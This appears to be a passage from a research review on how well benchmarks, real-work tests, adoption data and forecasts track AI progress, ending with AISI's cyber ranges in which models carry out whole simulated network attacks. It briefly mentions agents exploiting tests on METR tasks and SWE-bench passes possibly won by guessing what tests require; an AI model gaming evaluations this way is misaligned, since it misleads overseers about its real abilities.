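Other tests are somewhat less realistic than Epoch's but cover a wider range of work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects from freelancing platforms, spanning 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent in the early results automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

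Scores have since risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, and argues that it alone shows the model can do work that was previously impossible for AI. The result is good evidence of a lasting gain, because the projects are hard to practise for and the earlier scores were close to zero.

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, covers office work more broadly. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The company Mercor lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. On GDPval-AA, a version in which a judge assesses the finished work, the older and cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2. This may be because many GDPval tasks are now easy for both models, so the result depends on presentation. That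 fits Mowshowitz's experience that Fable 5.2 seems no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but has an advantage on long or difficult work.

An 80% score on GDPval and a low score on the Remote Labor Index can both be accurate, because a GDPval task comes with its materials and a clear request, while a freelance project can take days and involve many files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on both to rise as AI becomes more useful. But they warn that even these tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession.

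Tests on real work also cover only part of the work people do. Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval covers most of the work activities in its 44 occupations. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of all work activities in the economy, the highest share of the benchmarks compared, and that all of them together cover only 56.5%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, so tests of frontier models should focus on those fields rather than aim for broad coverage. Their 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology and cybersecurity, and leave out government and real estate. This selection is useful for spotting the first signs of a powerful new ability. But a gain on GDPx alone cannot show that AI has become more useful across the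 economy, because its designers picked the fields where they expected AI to matter most.

People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test of AI agents on 322 jobs from Upwork, a freelancing platform. Clients had posted and paid for these jobs and accepted the results. Expert freelancers then wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and a job could count as complete only if the agent met every critical criterion. Upwork chose jobs that suited automation, so the completion rate is probably higher than it would be for freelance work in general.

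### Developers with and without AI

All these tests measure whether AI can do a job alone. In 2025, METR tested whether AI helps people who already know the job. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the study they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

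The models of early 2025 scored well on programming benchmarks, so the trial showed a gap between scores and usefulness, at least for experts working on familiar code. It also showed that people can keep using and praising a tool that slows them down.

In February 2026 METR reported that the slowdown had ended and newer models were speeding developers up materially, but that its trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial finds no effect. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so each task may take longer from start to finish even though the developer completes more of them in a day.

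In another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected roughly half. At that rate, a model that scores 80% produces fixes that could be merged unchanged for about 40% of the tasks. Maintainers care about readability, the project's conventions and side effects elsewhere in the code, none of which the tests check. However, the agents had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the study is better evidence of what the benchmark score means than of the models' limits.

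### How OpenAI measures success on its own work

AI companies have much larger samples, because their researchers hand real tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures the results. An AI classifier reads the record of a session and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and excludes those whose outcome is uncertain.

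A follow-up from OpenAI appeared in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures for work that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models could explain the rise, but so could better choices about what to delegate, because success varies greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of training-run checks from a fifth to a half, the overall success rate would climb from 36% to 52% with no change in the agents. Conversely,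 researchers who trust a better model may give it harder tasks, which lowers the success rate.

These figures are not directly comparable with the time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper. OpenAI estimates how long every task would take a human instead of measuring it, and a researcher may write a request that relies on knowledge the agent lacks.

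Anthropic uses a different measure. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. A task can count as led by Claude even if a person corrected it, so the figures of 26% at Anthropic and 46% at OpenAI can't be used to judge which company's agents are better.

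### The dispute over 80% horizons

Naam used the data from OpenAI and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time with the length predicted from benchmarks. The predictions come from converting scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR time horizons. For the same models, the predicted lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. With predictions from the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

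Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If each group of tasks sits at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

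| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of the data looks sound. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months that METR measured on its longer tasks, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Only two points determine each curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so they are much less certain than the 50% values.

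The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. Counting exploits as failures, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours in the table. The true gap was probably wider, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, but it may still be closer to 10 than to 133. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself says its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, so the dispute is about the gap's size and cause.

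One of the three critics' objections that Naam lists is that Epoch's index may be the wrong starting point, and this objection has some merit. The index predicts METR's horizons fairly well, but nobody has measured an 80% horizon anywhere near 26.7 hours. METR considers even 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier suite, and it measured an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam's ratios for OpenAI, 33 and 133, differ fourfold mainly because the benchmark estimates differ. Much of the gap is therefore between real work and an extrapolation, rather than a test that a model has taken.

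Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. That might affect how capable the best AI is, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores predict. The public evidence also suggests a small lead at most. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score on its index in October. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but the redactions in METR's assessment make that hard to judge from outside. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and asks it to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

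The most important objection concerns impossible tasks. Some requests at work fail whoever attempts them, because the idea was wrong, the data do not exist or the instructions contradict each other. Benchmark designers remove such tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on tasks that can be done, with the slope of 0.6 from the worked example in the section on time horizons. Mixing in impossible tasks has this effect:

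| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to two thirds. If 20% are impossible, the model can never reach an 80% success rate, however short the task. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain much of Naam's ratio, as well as an 80% horizon that stays still while the 50% horizon grows. An easy check would be to give skilled researchers a sample of the same requests and see how many they complete.

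Naam's short horizons are more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, because it makes little difference to the manager why a task fails. The 50% horizon is better for tracking AI capabilities, because flawed requests distort it less.

### What surveys, revenue and usage logs count

Adoption surveys cover far more workplaces than any of these tests, but each measures something different. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup surveys workers rather than businesses. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

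More than half of employees can use AI when only a quarter of businesses do, because large firms employ more people. Suppose one firm has 70 employees and three others have 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, and everyone there does, adoption is 25% by firm and 70% by worker. Some employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge. Adoption figures depend just as much on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's figure falls from 53% to 16% when the question changes from occasional to daily use.

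In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Benchmark scores rose sharply over that period. However, the 37% includes every company that reported any effect, so it would not change even if the effect at each of them doubled.

Unlike these surveys, Epoch AI's polling records how much of a task people hand over to AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A move towards handing over whole tasks would be a better sign of rising ability than a few more percentage points of adoption.

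Revenue weights each customer by what they pay, so casual users count for less. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put AI companies' revenue growth at about threefold a year. But revenue depends on both price and usage. If revenue triples while the average price per token halves, customers are using six times as many tokens. A company can also raise revenue by moving customers to a more expensive model that does the same work slightly better.

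Usage logs give the most detailed figures on adoption. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 in October. Total agent running time rose from 3.1 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher workday. These figures measure activity rather than results, and OpenAI's researchers do not pay for the agent time themselves. In interviews, they still complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop".

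### Why adoption lags, and why it can suddenly jump

A worker gains from delegating a task only if instructing the agent and checking its work takes less time than the agent saves. Suppose an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, the rate that OpenAI reports, and the worker does the whole task by hand whenever it fails. If instructing and checking take half an hour, the worker spends 2.1 hours on average and saves 53 minutes. If they take an hour and a half, the worker spends 3.1 hours on average and loses 7 minutes.

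This helps to explain why programmers, who can check much of their work with automatic tests, took up agents early. A small gain in ability can also change behaviour a lot. If the success rate in the slow-to-check job rose from 46% to 55%, the loss of 7 minutes would become a saving of 9, and a whole profession might start delegating within a few months. Hong and colleagues similarly expect that work meeting 65% of the criteria saves little, but that people will hand over each task once AI can do it to the human standard. Even after a model is good enough, firms need time to give agents access to their files, decide who answers for mistakes and retrain staff.

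Adoption can rise without any gain in ability. The price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, which makes old abilities worth using for new purposes. Greater speed has a similar effect. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for a typical computer-use task that took GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, but scored only 7 points higher. Adoption also depends on supply, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a software company adds an assistant to a program that millions of people already use, the number of users can multiply overnight. Advertising and free trials also increase the number of users, on a smaller scale.

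Use of a model can also fall because its developer is worried about what it can do and restricts it. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and researchers moved much of that capacity to other models. Anyone judging the models by use alone would have thought Astra was in decline.

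Adoption figures are nearly useless for measuring abilities that are rare, dangerous or unreleased. One person could do great harm with a model that can help build a weapon, and that person would not report it in a survey. Adoption figures also don't show which model can do the hardest work. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks, so a count of users would rank it above Fable 5.2, which can do harder work.

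For ordinary abilities, some kinds of use are good evidence that a gain is lasting. Customers who keep paying after a trial ends have judged the results for themselves, and neither novelty nor a leaked test can explain their decision. It is also informative when people delegate longer tasks and keep accepting the output. Changes in behaviour can be more convincing than stated opinions. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, but that trade was hypothetical.

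### Whether use has ever led measurement

Evaluators usually test a public model on or soon after the day it is released, so benchmark scores are available before any figures on use. But a few cases suggest that users can notice a change before measurements capture it properly.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later described them as "alien tools". Many others changed their minds at about the same time. Benchmarks had moved first, with METR's time horizons rising faster from 2024, but it took the users' reversal to make clear when agents had become useful to an expert. That reversal also came before METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which exceeded what Cotra had expected a month earlier. A forecaster who had given more weight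 to users' reports in December might have been less surprised.

METR's developer trial is a stronger case. Developers refused to work without AI, a sign that the tools had become valuable, while the trial's data still understated the speed-up. The trial is also the best reason for caution, because a year earlier developers had been just as convinced that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

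The falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours is a third example, but it differs from the others because no public benchmark tests whether a model can repair a company's internal research systems. Evidence of that skill could come only from use, and outsiders first saw it in September 2026, when OpenAI chose to publish the data.

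## Which indicators predicted lasting change

It is fairer to judge indicators only by forecasts published before the result, with a named measure and a date, because in hindsight it is easy to find some indicator that moved before AI became more useful. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the best score will stay the same or that the recent trend will continue in a straight line. Few forecasts about AI meet all these conditions, but some of those that do are informative.

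### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems of which the best model could then solve 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the predictions with the results:

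| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH forecast missed by 38 percentage points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 43. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was too optimistic.

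Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high.

The limit Hypermind's website placed on how much uncertainty forecasters could express does not explain the error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would pass 50.3% by 2026. A better starting point, suggested by a reader of Steinhardt's post, is how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

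The next round of forecasts was more accurate. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had published a year earlier. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Steinhardt's forecasts about level with those of the crowd on the website Metaculus, followed by those of AI experts in a separate tournament, then those of generalists with strong forecasting records in other fields. The generalists initially gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. The experts may have done better partly because some of them probably saw Minerva's result before they answered.

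### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Two sets of forecasts made in early 2025 or shortly before can be used to compare people's predictions with those of a formula. The human forecasts came from 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period.

The formula comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of the best models by release date, and a logistic curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. To forecast a score, they extended the line to a future date to get a rating, then used the curve to convert that rating to a score. The table below gives their forecasts for well-tuned agents where they had the data, and the results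 reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
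| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A no-change baseline, using the best scores just after o3's announcement, would have been off by 30. Most of the errors were underestimates, but both sets of forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified.

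Respondents' forecasts were not clearly more accurate than extrapolation. The formula was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues had results only from lightly tuned agents. Epoch AI attributes the respondents' error on Cybench partly to their not extending the existing trend. Expertise seems to have helped some individuals, since Cotra, who forecasts AI progress professionally, came third. Respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate.

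Pimpale and colleagues tested their approach by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 points using release date and 19.7 points using training compute. But compute did slightly better than release date when they predicted scores directly, without the ratings. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

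They also forecast when agents would reach fixed scores, with mixed results. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* (van Weelie, 2026). They expected 90% on Cybench in December 2026, but Huang reports in a newsletter that Mythos Preview had saturated it in April, at the very start of their 95% interval. Agents reached the expert level on RE-Bench a year earlier than forecast, although that result covers only five of the seven tasks.

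The forecast of the SWE-bench Verified score was almost exactly right about the date, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the score may not reflect skill at repairing software. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's engineers had found seriously faulty. Some of those solutions may have come from guesswork about what the tests required, or from memorization.

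### Scenarios and the choice of scoring date

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, so the forecast missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. The scenario also predicted 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent (*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025)). *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that the OSWorld prediction came true only weeks late, but it relies on a revised version of the benchmark and an agent that chose the best of ten attempts.

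*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment by the developers of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure rises to 75% if every prediction counts equally, because nearly half of the predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the rate predicted by the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the rate shown in the graph its developers first published, which contained an error. Someone could therefore call the forecast a success or a failure by choosing between these two numbers after the fact.

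Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even an optimistic forecast based on the correct one would have reached only about $19 billion. *AI 2027* came closer for OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was roughly $20 billion.

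How accurate a trend line looks also depends on when it is checked. In October 2025 Ho and colleagues projected that the frontier would rise by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the current scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A line drawn at that rate from GPT-5's score almost exactly matches the record on 1 September 2026. By early November the line was ten points below the new record, set by Fable 5.2, and the rise since October 2025 had been about 70% larger than projected.

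### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems rather than recall familiar ones. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which usually takes people about 30 seconds.

Larger language models barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%. Then in December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough, but also forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation.

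The o3 preview's score already called for caution because OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different version and scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. At least two members of the public solved every task in it. The results as of May 2025 come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*:

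| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects (2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (2020 competition) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Within a year, newer models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggested that o3's gains extended beyond one kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November.

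### Which evidence from 2025 pointed the right way

The 3% that o3 scored on ARC-AGI-2 gave almost no information. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can pick up a few points by luck or with crude shortcuts. On the logistic curve from the section on ceilings, a model at 3% that gains a full unit of ability still scores only about 8%. The result showed that o3 was far from human performance on harder puzzles, but not whether its gain on the easier ones was narrow.

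Results on unrelated tests predicted lasting change much better. o3 also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. A model that had only practised ARC's coloured-grid puzzles would not have improved at repairing software or at advanced mathematics. These scores were published when o3 was announced, before anyone had tested it on ARC-AGI-2.

By the end of the year, results from other developers had confirmed the gain. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle. The o3 preview, at its cheaper setting, had cost about $26 a puzzle on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Anyone tracking the falling cost and the spread of gains across tests and developers would have recognized o3's gain as lasting well before ARC-AGI-2 scores approached 100%.

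The later ARC-AGI-2 scores are weaker evidence of lasting gains than they seem. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize's prompt gives the puzzles' colours as numbers without explaining the code or naming the test, yet Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning. Because ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, training on one probably helps with the other.

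Small purpose-built systems can now do well on this benchmark too. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles with open-source systems that run offline, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal). A score of 95.8% therefore does not by itself prove that a model reasons well about unfamiliar problems. The later gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games are somewhat better evidence of such reasoning because the format is new.

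ARC Prize credits the two tests with signalling that AI agents would soon be able to do useful programming. The timing supports this, since o3's jump came about a year before experts such as Karpathy changed their minds about agents. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, which measures programming more directly, jumped at the same time. ARC-AGI-1 had also failed to reflect an earlier large change. Between 2021 and mid-2023, the best MATH score rose from 7% to 70%, while language models' ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed near zero.

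### A jump that stayed with the puzzles

The ARChitects, a team in the 2024 ARC competition, raised the best result on the private puzzles from about 34% to 53.5% (one ineligible entry scored 55.5%). Their system was a language model that kept training on each new puzzle's examples during the test. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell to 2.5%, almost the same as o3's.

The two systems scored nearly the same on both tests in May 2025, but only o3's jump came with gains in other fields. The ARChitects had built their system for the puzzles, and it brought no improvement in programming or mathematics. But its method was useful for the next set of puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of systems built for these tests, lists the team's 2025 entry at 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2, and that year's winner also trained during the test.

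A more extreme case is the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters whose paper won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. It scores around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than o4-mini on both tests in the table above, although it is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 and can only solve puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to specialised methods because most of its puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning and brute-force search can find many of the rules.

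### How the indicators compare

The table combines these cases with the evidence from earlier sections. The lead times are rough, because each depends on only a few episodes.

| Indicator | What it predicted | Typical lead | Known failures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A general rise in scores | Months to years | Missed gains from reinforcement learning; outsiders' estimates can be off fourfold | Moderate for direction, weak for particular abilities |
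| Pretraining loss | A model's strength before reinforcement learning | Weeks to months | GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower | Moderate, mostly from developers' own data |
| One benchmark | Later scores on similar tests | Up to a year | Leaks, ceilings and floors; maintainers would reject about half of passing SWE-bench fixes (METR) | Weak |
| Jumps on several unrelated benchmarks | Useful programming agents, after o3 | About a year | Tests may share the same bias towards mathematics and code | Moderate, but from one main case |
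| Composite index | The general trend in capability | Up to a year | Ten points too low by November 2026 | Moderate |
| Time horizons | Success on longer software tasks | Up to a year | The original seven-month trend was too slow | Moderate for software, weak elsewhere |
| Forecasting surveys | Benchmark scores a year ahead | One year | MATH in 2022; revenue in 2025 | Moderate |
| Tests on real work | Which tasks employers can hand over | Little or none | Small samples; pass marks hide partial progress | Strong as confirmation, weak as a forecast |
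| Paid use and revenue | Continued demand | None | Prices and supply also change them | Strong as confirmation for ordinary work |

A famous benchmark can be a poor predictor. Ho and colleagues compared 18 benchmarks with METR's time horizons. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model, even though it and METR's measure both mostly cover software work. FrontierMath predicted them best, explaining 97% of the variation, but only about ten models had results on both measures. With so few models, one of the 18 benchmarks was likely to fit very well by luck.

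### Why successful indicators look better than they are

The whole record is skewed because people remember and write about the indicators that were right and forget the rest. Suppose that 20 indicators each have an independent, even chance of being right about each of three developments. The chance that at least one gets all three right is 93%, even though none of them has any predictive value.

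A forecasting record looks less impressive when it includes every prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten forecasts a year and grades them itself in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its forecasts from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Many of the report's forecasts were about events that seemed unlikely at the time, so even a hit rate below half may show some skill, but readers couldn't judge that from the 33 hits alone.

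Many prominent predictions are also hard to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major claims from a widely read 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

There are far fewer independent cases than forecasts. The 2025 predictions for programming, mathematics and computer use all depended heavily on how much reasoning models would improve, so a forecaster who was right about that would probably have done well on all of them. If surprises with the same cause are counted together, there have been perhaps three large ones since 2021: the jump in mathematics in 2022, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and the faster progress of 2026. No indicator in the table has a record of predicting all three, and even if one did, three cases would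 be too few to show that it was reliable.

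## Did the indicators give warning in cybersecurity and biology?

In cybersecurity, an AI model first took over a simulated company network in April 2026, about five months before British officials began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. In biology, models were already beating experts on written tests in 2025, but a laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices.

### From small exercises to simulated networks

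The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that AISI began by questioning models in a chat window and then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

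These exercises test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes them as too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI, with little of the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

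In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, never finished but averaged 16 steps, which is halfway through. The step count therefore showed progress before April that a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6. The same version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

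OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), it scored 71.4% on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Two developers had reached the same level within weeks, so one company's training for the test was unlikely to explain the jump.

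AISI also tracked the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

A rough calculation shows how wide the gap was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks at that success rate. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised this to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September, and AISI has timed people on few of the long tasks, but neither is likely to explain a twelvefold gap. The set of tasks had also become too easy to show how much better the next model was.

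### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in.

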